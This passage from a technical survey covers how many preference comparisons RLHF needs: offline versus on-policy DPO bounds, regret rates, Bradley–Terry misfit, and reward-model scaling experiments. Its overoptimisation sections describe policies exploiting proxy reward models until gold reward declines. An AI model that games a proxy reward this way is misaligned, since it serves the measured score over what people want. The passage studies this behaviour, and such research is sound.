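Even an inaccurate first policy makes the next batch 28 times as informative. Matching the result in the last row using only pairs from the reference policy would take about 2.5 million comparisons. The improvement stops there, however. Each comparison is still one noisy choice, so a policy that already samples from the target needs a larger batch to become more accurate.

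### The limit for a fixed dataset

Kim and colleagues prove how much worse learning from a fixed dataset can be than collecting new comparisons during training. Their policies have the form π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,a)), where the feature vectors φ(x,a) have length at most 1 and the weights θ have length at most R. Up to a constant for each prompt, θ·φ is η times the reward, so a weaker KL penalty (larger η) means a larger R.

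The hard problems have one prompt and d responses, each with its own weight. All the candidate target policies are nearly uniform, but the reference policy gives one response almost every time. With d = 10 and R = 5, it gives that response 94% of the time and each of the others 0.6%. For any learner that sees n comparisons from the reference policy, some candidate target leaves an expected forward KL of at least order

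min(C/n, 1/d²).

Here C grows as e^R. The bound is capped at 1/d² when n is small, because the candidates are so similar that even a poor guess has a small divergence. Ignoring constants, C is about 150 in this example, so the bound stays at 0.01 until n reaches about 15,000 and then falls as 1/n.

A fixed dataset can therefore still give the fast rate, and Kim and colleagues note that plain maximum likelihood essentially achieves it on these problems. The drawback is the factor C, which no method of fitting the same data can remove.

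The paper also states that offline learning needs order C/ε² comparisons, where ε is the error in the weights θ. This error falls as √(C/n). KL divergence is roughly the square of the weight error, so it falls as C/n. The C/ε² requirement looks like the slow rate because ε is the weight error, not the KL divergence. With C = 100 and a million comparisons, the weight error is of order 0.01 and the KL divergence is of order 0.0001.

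### DPO on the policy's own responses

The on-policy algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse is ordinary DPO in rounds:

1. Draw n prompts, and two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Ask a rater which response is better.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on this batch alone, with the original model still serving as π0. The result becomes the current policy.

The method uses no exploration bonus and no pessimism. Its analysis relies on a bound for a single round. If the current weights are within distance r of the target's, the squared weight error after the update is at most of order R²·C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within that distance. The bound omits dimension and logarithmic factors and assumes that rewards stay in a fixed range. A smaller error thus improves coverage, which reduces the next error.

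In general, C(r) is at most e^(2r). With C(r) set to that maximum, R = 5 and 100,000 comparisons per round, the bound on the squared error falls from 25 to 5.5 after the first round, then to 0.027, 0.0003 and 0.00026 over the next three, and stays there. A single batch of 400,000 comparisons from the reference policy gives a bound of 1.4.

The main theorem lets the developer choose a shrinkage factor q between 0 and 1. If each batch contains at least order C(R)/q² comparisons, then after K rounds, with high probability,

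KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ max( order R²/n, R²q^(2K) ).

Only the second term, which bounds what remains of the initial error, falls exponentially with the number of rounds, K. The first term depends on the batch size n, and more rounds do not reduce it.

To bring the weight error below ε, the developer therefore needs about log(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of order R²/ε² or C comparisons, whichever is larger. The paper's introduction gives the total as C·log(1/ε) and calls the advantage over offline learning exponential, but that total omits the R²/ε² term. The table includes the term and uses R = 10 and C = e^R, but it leaves out constants, dimension factors and further logarithms.

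| Weight error ε | Fixed dataset | On-policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 51,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 | 22 times |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million | 220 times |
| 0.001 | 22 billion | 100 million | 220 times |

The reduction levels off at a factor of C/R² because both totals eventually grow as 1/ε². On-policy sampling leaves this rate unchanged but replaces a constant that is exponential in R with one that is quadratic. The gain is large when the penalty is weak. At R = 2, however, C is about 7 and R² is 4, so the reduction levels off at less than a factor of two.

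The theorem's constants are too large to guide practice. With ten features and q = 1/2, the required batch is more than a million times C, before counting the logarithm. The advice about when to collect comparisons may be more useful. If C(r) grows faster than r², the developer can start with a batch of order C, shrink the batches as coverage improves, and finish with one large batch of order R²/ε². The total number of comparisons is then of order C + R²/ε², with no extra factor for the number of rounds.

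### Two rounds of sampling

Zhao and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that two batches can be enough. They first draw m pairs from the reference policy, fit a reward by maximum likelihood and insert it into the closed form to get an intermediate policy. They then draw n pairs from the intermediate policy and refit the reward on all m + n comparisons. For a regularised gap of order ε, the batches have to be of order

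m = η²D² and n = η/ε,

each multiplied by log N and by e^B, where N is the size of the reward class and B is the largest reward. D² is the largest possible ratio between the squared reward error on any single response and the average squared error on pairs from the reference policy.

The first batch reduces the average squared error to about 1/(η²D²), so no reward is off by more than about 1/η. An error of that size changes a policy's probabilities only by a constant factor. The intermediate policy therefore gives every response at least e^(−4) times the probability that any policy between the target and the final one gives it. By the second-order expansion behind the fast rate, the gap is at most a constant times η times the squared error on the second batch, which is of order 1/n.

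Coverage therefore adds to the number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying it. With η = 10, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two batches contain 100,000 and 10,000 comparisons, ignoring common factors, for a total of 110,000. If D² multiplied η/ε, the total would be 10 million. In simulations with five responses and a uniform reference policy, splitting the comparisons equally between the two policies gave a much smaller gap than drawing them all from the reference policy.

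D² is a demanding measure, though, because it covers every response, including ones the target policy almost never gives. If each response has a separate reward, D² is at least one divided by the frequency of the rarest response, which is extremely large for text. Zhao and colleagues also use a different condition that concerns only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Under that condition, they get a sample complexity in which coverage multiplies η/ε, and they leave open whether coverage could be added instead, as it is with D².

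Kim and colleagues remove coverage from the bound by choosing some of the responses deliberately. In each of two rounds, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution called a G-optimal design, which spreads measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. For comparisons, only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so the construction first finds the best distribution over responses for each prompt and then sets how often to use each prompt. With one prompt and a separate reward for each response, the design samples every response equally often, much like the earlier plan of comparing all pairs.

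On the order of dR²/ε² comparisons per round are then enough for an error of ε, measured over responses from the target policy. The theorem requires ε to be at most about 1/d. With ε that small, the first round is accurate enough that no log-probability ratio is off by more than a constant, so the first learned policy covers the target well, and the second round reduces the error to ε.

Developers can compute the design before training, unlike the exploration policy in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, which needs updating in each of about d rounds. But the computation requires a list of all prompts and responses and a separate optimisation for each prompt. For a language model, raters might also have to compare strings that no sensible policy would generate.

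### Logarithmic regret

With one new observation per round, a regularised gap of A/t in round t adds up to about A·log T over T rounds. Logarithmic regret, in the online sense of a running total, is therefore the counterpart of the 1/n rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound without a coverage assumption. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response in proportion to its uncertainty, and then samples from the closed-form policy. Its total regret is of order

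η·E·log(NT/δ).

E is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can mispredict new responses after fitting all the earlier ones. For linear rewards, it is about the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof mirrors the one for the pessimistic algorithm KL-PCB, where the squared error is largest under the target policy. Here the bonus keeps every estimate above the true reward, so the squared error is largest under the learned policy. That policy also collects the data, so the data includes responses whose rewards are overestimated. The theorem is for numerical ratings, but Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a similar bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

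The logarithm is unavoidable. For one prompt with A responses and numerical ratings, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that every algorithm's worst-case total regret is at least of order ηA·log(T/(η²A)) when η is below √(T/A). Above that threshold, the total returns to the slow rate of order √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor. With ten responses and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is η = 100.

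These results give an average online regret of about ηA·(log T)/T, compared with Ji and colleagues' fixed-dataset limit of ηAC/n for one prompt. Collecting new comparisons therefore replaces the coverage coefficient C with roughly log T. For 100,000 rounds log T is about 12, so by these bounds online learning helps only when C is well above 12. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^η, so it cannot reach 12 until η is about 2.5. The comparison is rough because it omits constants and the online average includes the poor early rounds.

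### Do online learners need an exploration bonus?

Exploration bonuses are hard to compute for neural networks, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that regret is logarithmic even without one. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, then draws one response from the resulting closed-form policy and the other from the reference policy. This works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy gives every response at least e^(−η) times its probability under the reference policy, so it retains enough of the reference policy's randomness to explore.

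The price is a factor of e^η or more in the regret. Wang and colleagues put the factor in that analysis at η·e^(2η), multiplied by the eluder dimension E, and then replace E with log T. Their proof is short. Any two closed-form policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on every response, so the squared error under a new policy is at most e^(2η) times the average error under all earlier ones. That average falls as 1/t, and adding up the rounds gives order

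η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

This improves on the bound for exploration bonuses when the eluder dimension E exceeds e^(2η)·log T. With T = 5,000 rounds, that threshold is about 63 at η = 1 and about 190,000 at η = 5.

The proof does not show that new comparisons help, because it never uses the fact that later policies are better than earlier ones. If all the comparisons came from the reference policy, the same argument would work with a factor of e^η in place of e^(2η). The result is evidence that online learners don't need a bonus when the penalty is strong, but any argument for collecting new data has to rely on other theorems.

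Simulation results are mixed on whether exploration lowers regret. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, with six responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with exploration. Wang and colleagues used numerical ratings, three prompts and three responses, and varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling did much better than KL-UCB at small and moderate η, but worse when η was large enough to make the penalty very weak. The size of the exploration bonus may explain the difference at small η, since an unnecessarily large bonus wastes rounds on poor responses.

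Drawing the second response from the reference policy is also riskier when rewards have a wider range, because a good policy would then win nearly every comparison. SE-POPO avoids this problem.

Logarithmic regret is also possible with penalties other than KL. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves that greedy sampling has regret of order η·d⁴·(log T)² under any strongly convex penalty, even when preferences are cyclic. The result assumes that the available responses cover all d features well, and the d⁴ factor is large even with few features (10,000 for ten).

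### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled two new summaries per post in each of five rounds. The offline version trained for five epochs on the first round's data. Over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off and even got worse after its first epoch.

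This experiment favours the on-policy version because that version trained on five times as many different comparisons and never repeated one. Repetition is a known cause of overfitting. A fairer control would draw five fresh batches from the initial model.

The second experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with feedback from a reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the initial model scored 32.0%. Offline DPO and distillation ran for three epochs, and offline REBEL ran for five.

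| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 |

DPO's win rate rose 13.5 points over three rounds. Round 1 contributed 7.9 of those points, but it is effectively offline because its responses come from the initial model. The two later rounds added 5.6. On-policy DPO finished 4 points ahead of the offline version, and both raised the average of six academic benchmarks from 68.7 to just over 70. New responses clearly helped, but a win rate after three rounds cannot confirm exponential convergence.

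REBEL's decline after round 3 fits a prediction in the paper. REBEL measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, so K exact updates give a policy proportional to π0·exp(Kηr), which collapses onto the response with the highest reward as K grows. In the South Africa example at η = 1, the right answer's probability would go from 65% to 93% to 99% over three rounds, although the target is 65%. Either keeping π0 as the reference or subtracting the reward that the policy already reflects avoids this. But the decline was only 0.9 points, and the penalty strength also changed between REBEL's early rounds.

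### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Collecting human labels between rounds is slow, so developers often use a language model or a reward model as the judge, as these experiments did. The on-policy DPO theorem assumes that labels follow the true preference probabilities. Kim and colleagues note that if labels follow the judge's probabilities instead, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. More labels then bring the policy closer to those preferences, even where they differ from the true ones.

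Suppose the judge gives long answers an extra point, and half of the target policy's answers are long. At η = 1, the policy converges to giving long answers 73% of the time, and the regularised gap settles at 0.11 no matter how many labels the judge supplies.

A judge that provides scores removes the noise of individual choices. For on-policy distillation from such scores, Kim and colleagues prove that the average absolute error in the policy's log-ratios is at most of order

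max( 1/n, R·q^K, e ),

where e is the reward model's own error on the same scale. Without e, the unsquared error would fall as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for noisy comparisons. But the reward model's error remains, and cheap labels soon make it the largest term.

A reward model's labels also add no information about people's preferences. If developers fitted the model to n human comparisons, any policy trained on its labels depends only on those comparisons and what the model learned in pretraining. Unless that prior knowledge helps, the offline lower bound still applies, with n counting only the human comparisons.

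If a judge always picks the response with the higher score, even a tiny difference in scores produces a unanimous preference. On-policy DPO can then overfit these labels just as DPO overfits a small sample, and collecting more labels will not correct the overfitting.

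## Do the rates hold for real human preferences and real reward models?

Nearly all the rates so far assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, more comparisons reduce the error of a fitted reward only down to a floor. A rate proved for a simple class of rewards may also be a poor guide to how a large neural reward model improves with data, even when raters follow Bradley–Terry.

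### A cycle that no reward fits

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with one prompt and three responses. Across all raters, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. The log-odds of each win are log 2, so a reward that fitted all three pairs would need

r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃ = r₃ − r₁ = log 2.

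The three reward differences must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. These preferences would require a sum of 3 log 2, or about 2.1, so no reward model of any size can fit them.

This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. The pooled choices then form exactly this cycle.

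If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair, as in the earlier example of a cycle. Its expected loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities, so the floor is 0.057. The table adds the average estimation error from large-sample theory, which is 1/n for the Bradley–Terry fit and 1.5/n for a model with a separate probability for each pair.

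| Comparisons n | Excess loss, Bradley–Terry fit | Excess loss, separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.00015 |

The fitted probabilities still converge at the fast rate, but to the wrong values. A policy that maximises the fitted reward never settles on one response. The three rewards differ only by sampling noise, so at every n the policy picks the response whose reward the noise raised most.

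The choice of comparisons affects which model the fit converges to. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fitted model approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. If raters almost never compare responses 1 and 3, the fit matches the other two pairs and gives response 1 a reward 2 log 2 higher than response 3. It then predicts that response 1 wins 80% of the time, although people prefer response 3 two-thirds of the time.

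### Measuring the misfit

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the failed sum into a general measure of misfit. Let f(a,b) be the true log-odds that people prefer a to b. For any three responses, the curl is

f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a).

The triangle-curl, I, is the average squared curl over prompts and responses drawn from the data distribution. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it can be positive even when preferences contain no cycle. For example, if people prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each 73% of the time (log-odds of about 1), the ranking is consistent but the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a to c 88% of the time.

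The triangle-curl gives upper and lower bounds on the floor. An error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the expected logistic loss, and the closest reward differences leave a mean squared error of I/3, so the floor is at most I/24. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the floor is at least δ²I/6.

In the cycle example, if every response is drawn with equal probability, I is 0.96 and the two bounds are 0.018 and 0.040. The actual floor is 0.038. (It is lower than 0.057 because a third of the pairs now consist of the same response twice.)

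For DPO with a neural network whose rewards are clipped to between −B and B, Wills and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most the sum of three parts:

1. **Approximation error**, which shrinks as the network grows.
2. **Structural error**, I/24, which neither a larger network nor more data can reduce.
3. **Estimation error**, 8R + 2·log(1 + e^(2B))·√(log(2/α)/(2n)), where α is the probability that the bound fails and R measures how well the network can fit random noise on n examples.

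A larger network reduces the first part but can increase R. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, the 1/√n term alone stays above 0.04 until n reaches about 21,000. The slow rate of this term comes from the cruder proof method described earlier. In the cycle example, the estimation error falls faster, as 1/n.

Measuring the floor for real preferences is a separate problem, and Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating the triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it directly requires three responses to the same prompt and repeated judgements of all three pairs, which most preference datasets lack.

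Pukdee and colleagues offer a partial check of whether the Bradley–Terry model fits a dataset, based on how the dataset was made. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, the model holds exactly, and the reward is the log-ratio of their distributions. A dataset that creates preferred responses by editing rejected ones strongly violates this condition, so the model may fit it badly. A violation is only grounds for suspicion, because preferences may follow the Bradley–Terry model even when the condition fails.

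### Do richer features make the misfit worse?

Dong and colleagues split the excess loss differently, into an "embedding loss" and an "agreement cost". A reward model can only distinguish responses that have different features, and the embedding loss is the information lost when different responses share the same features. The agreement cost is the misfit that remains between the preferences visible through the features and any single reward. They argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to increase the agreement cost by exposing more preference cycles, so an intermediate number of features can be best.

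In the cycle example, the total stays at 0.057, but the features determine whether it is embedding loss or agreement cost. It is all embedding loss if the features cannot distinguish response 1 from response 3, and all agreement cost if they distinguish all three responses.

With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, adding features can never increase the smallest achievable total, because the reward function does not have to use them. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, however, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. That pattern must come from limits on the data, the fitting or the reward function.

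### Giving up the single reward

A general preference model predicts the winner of each pair without giving each response a score, so it can represent cyclic preferences. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue that this flexibility makes the model less accurate on limited data and therefore easier for a policy to exploit.

Their example has one prompt, K responses and m judgements of every pair. A scalar reward does exist, and the probability that response i beats response j is 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ. The general model estimates each pair from its own m judgements. The reward model estimates each response's reward from all K − 1 pairs that include it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any preference probability is at most

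√( log(K(K−1)/δ)/(2m) ) for the general model and

√( 2(K−1)·log(2K/δ)/(mK²) ) for the reward model.

With 100 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, the error bound for ten responses is 19 percentage points without pooling and 10 with it. For a hundred responses, the bounds are 25 and 4 points. The ratio between them grows roughly as √K. Both errors fall as 1/√m, so pooling changes the constant but not the rate.

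The example assumes that some reward fits the true preferences exactly, but the reward model's main weakness is that there may be no such reward. Suppose that, for ten responses, the best possible reward is off by 5 percentage points on a typical pair. If the true probabilities are near 50% and each pair is judged m times, the general model's mean squared error is about 1/(4m), and the reward model's is about 0.05² + 1/(20m). The general model becomes more accurate only after about 80 judgements of every pair, or 3,600 in total for one prompt. A neural preference model would need fewer because it also shares information across prompts and responses, but a small misfit can still be worth accepting when data are scarce.

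### Margins and connectivity

Developers often need only the order of two responses, which a reward model can get right even if its rewards are inaccurate. Pukdee and colleagues show that the accuracy of this ordering depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true reward gap between two responses, and the model orders them correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons constrain rewards on the test responses.

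Connectivity, λ, is the smallest value of a ratio taken over every two candidate reward functions. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their reward gaps on the compared pairs, and the denominator is the variance of their disagreement over test responses to the same prompt. When λ is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly everything raters compared and still rank the test responses differently. λ is roughly the inverse of a coverage coefficient. For a fixed set of items, it corresponds to an eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which is why a chain of comparisons has a low λ.

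If a fixed class of bounded rewards contains the true one, the squared error in reward gaps on test responses is at most of order 1/(λ√n). The slow rate again comes from the cruder proof method. A bound on the error also gives a bound on accuracy. For example, if the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 4% of pairs can have an error above 1. If 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1, the reward model then ranks at least 86% of pairs correctly.

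Pukdee and colleagues tested both properties on real data. They trained a linear reward on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. For the test, they used UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
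| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP has the smallest margins but outperforms both safety datasets, which is consistent with its much higher connectivity. But PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback benefits from being tested on its own kind of data. Four datasets can show that the source of the comparisons matters at a fixed n, but they can't establish a formula.

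A reward model can do well on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and still do poorly on another dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from smaller teacher models. One, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, was 0.3 points more accurate than its teacher on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 4.7 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic's helpfulness data it was 2.6 points less accurate, even though training included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained features. A curve of accuracy against n therefore depends heavily on where the test pairs come from.

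### What more comparisons have bought

An early fitted curve appears in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For reward models with P parameters trained on n helpfulness comparisons, held-out accuracy was roughly

0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(n/80,000).

With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point to accuracy, and so does making the model about four times larger. On a dataset of summaries, however, no simple formula fitted, because accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion.

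Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, went much further. They collected 15 million pairs from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a single epoch. They then measured the logistic loss on three kinds of test:

- On three tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as off-topic replies or inserted errors, the loss fell as a power of n for every model size.
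- On six tests with checkable answers, the result depended on model size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.
- On three tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style, because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the human and AI judges behind the subjective tests rewarded both. Controlling for style put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but it didn't make the loss fall with more data. The best amount of data also depended on how the model was used. When the largest model picked the best of 256 responses, its scores peaked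 at 0.6 million pairs on AlpacaEval and kept rising until 10 million on Arena Hard, another chat benchmark.

These results look like an error floor, though cyclic preferences are not necessarily the cause. If StackExchange voters and chatbot users want different things, a reward model would not learn what chatbot users want from more StackExchange votes, even if each group's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

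The forum data did help as a starting point. The table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, after fine-tuning on other preference data.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Accuracy without forum data (%) | Accuracy with forum data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
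| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Adding fifteen million forum pairs raised scores by about 2 points for the smaller datasets and by less than 1 for the largest. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after people and language models checked them. On average over seven benchmarks, its 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that better data can make up for a much smaller model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of n, because the quality of the data changed along with the quantity.

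### Measured overoptimisation

To measure overoptimisation, researchers again replace the human raters with a large, fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores they treat as the true reward. They then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's choices.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this approach for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They found that the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, then declined. They also varied the number of comparisons, but found its effect "not as cleanly described" as that of the reward model's size. A 2024 follow-up by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods.

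Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the missing dependence on data. In their theory, each response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen n comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy can raise the expected reward by at most

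σ·√( 2·min(K, log(1 + 2pn)) ).

The formula follows from the fact that the best of m draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above average. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. A policy can get within a constant factor of the limit if raters compare every pair in a set of about √(2n) responses. The theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow with log n, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

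Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them for one epoch. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled N responses, with N up to 8,192, and kept the one the proxy scored highest. They recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a + b·√(log n), where n is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in log n explained 99.0%, one in √n 80%, and a straight line in n 57%.

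The first form also fitted best for the larger proxies. When labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them, the first form still explained around 95% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. For the smallest, log n fitted slightly better.

The experiments support the formula better than they support its explanation. Taken literally, the theory allows no gain on responses that raters never compared, but the experiments measured gains only on new prompts. The proxy must have generalised through its features, which the theory represents only through the overlap p. The experiments also trained no policies, and the choice of N relied on the gold reward, which a developer cannot see.

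### Has anyone measured a 1/n or 1/√n rate?

None of these studies has tested a 1/n or 1/√n rate on a full-size language model. With human labels the true reward is unknown, so researchers can't calculate the error. With a gold reward model they can, but Aouad and colleagues compared only curves that rise without limit. The theory of regret predicts instead that the reward approaches a ceiling, with a shortfall of order 1/√n in the worst case.

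Their result is still relevant to this question. The ten models behind the main fit were evenly spaced in √(log n). With that spacing, if the points lay exactly on the √(log n) curve, a curve approaching a ceiling at rate 1/√n would explain 89% of their variation, and one approaching at rate 1/n would explain 69%. Under the √(log n) curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three-quarters as much reward as doubling it from 600 to 1,200, compared with about a sixteenth as much under a 1/√n approach to a ceiling.

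So the proxies were probably not converging at 1/√n or 1/n over this range. A much slower power of n, like those for neural rewards with many features, could look almost the same as logarithmic growth. So could a mixture of easy and hard prompts that the proxy learns at different times.

Progress was also slow in a small simulation by Pukdee and colleagues. They trained a two-layer network on comparisons of 16 items with known rewards, using both preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and preferences they had altered to violate it.

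| Comparisons | Reward error, model right | Reward error, model wrong | Preference error, model right | Preference error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error is the distance from the best Bradley–Terry reward, which was the same in both cases. This error shrank similarly whether or not the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The error in preference probabilities stayed much larger when the model was wrong, which is the floor that the theory predicts.

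When the model was right, the reward error shrank only about 2.5-fold with 1,024 times as many comparisons, whereas an error falling as 1/√n would shrink 32-fold. Overfitting or incomplete training may explain part of the difference, because the rate for a fixed set of items assumes an exact maximum likelihood fit and the network trained for 200 epochs at every sample size. Developers also stop training real reward models long before an exact fit.

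### Dividing a budget

Comparisons are only one of the things a developer pays for. Policy training also needs prompts and sampled responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective measured during training and the true one. With N prompts and k responses to each, the sampling part of the bound is proportional to

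1/√N + 1/√(Nk).

If every response costs the same and prompts are free, the best choice is one response per prompt, because a new prompt reduces both terms. In practice, processing a new prompt has its own cost, while further responses can reuse that work. The bound is then lowest at

k = (cost of a prompt / cost of a response)^(2/3),

or one response if this is below 1. If a prompt costs 8 times as much as a response, the rule gives 4 responses per prompt. A refined version gives more responses per prompt when rewards vary more between responses to the same prompt than between prompts.

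The number of preference labels affects a separate term, √C times the root-mean-square reward error on the data, where C is the χ² coverage coefficient of the policy. More prompts and responses do not reduce this term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward error is 0.1 and C is 25, the term is 0.5. With 10,000 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, the sampling part is about 0.03 before applying a factor that depends on the KL penalty.

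Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how many labels to buy, but if the squared reward error falls as 1/n, their term falls as √(C/n), so collecting four times as many labels has the same effect on it as dividing C by four. When the policy has moved far from the data, labelling its current responses may therefore be cheaper than collecting more comparisons of the old kind. The case for improving coverage is even stronger if the reward error falls as slowly as the experiments suggest.
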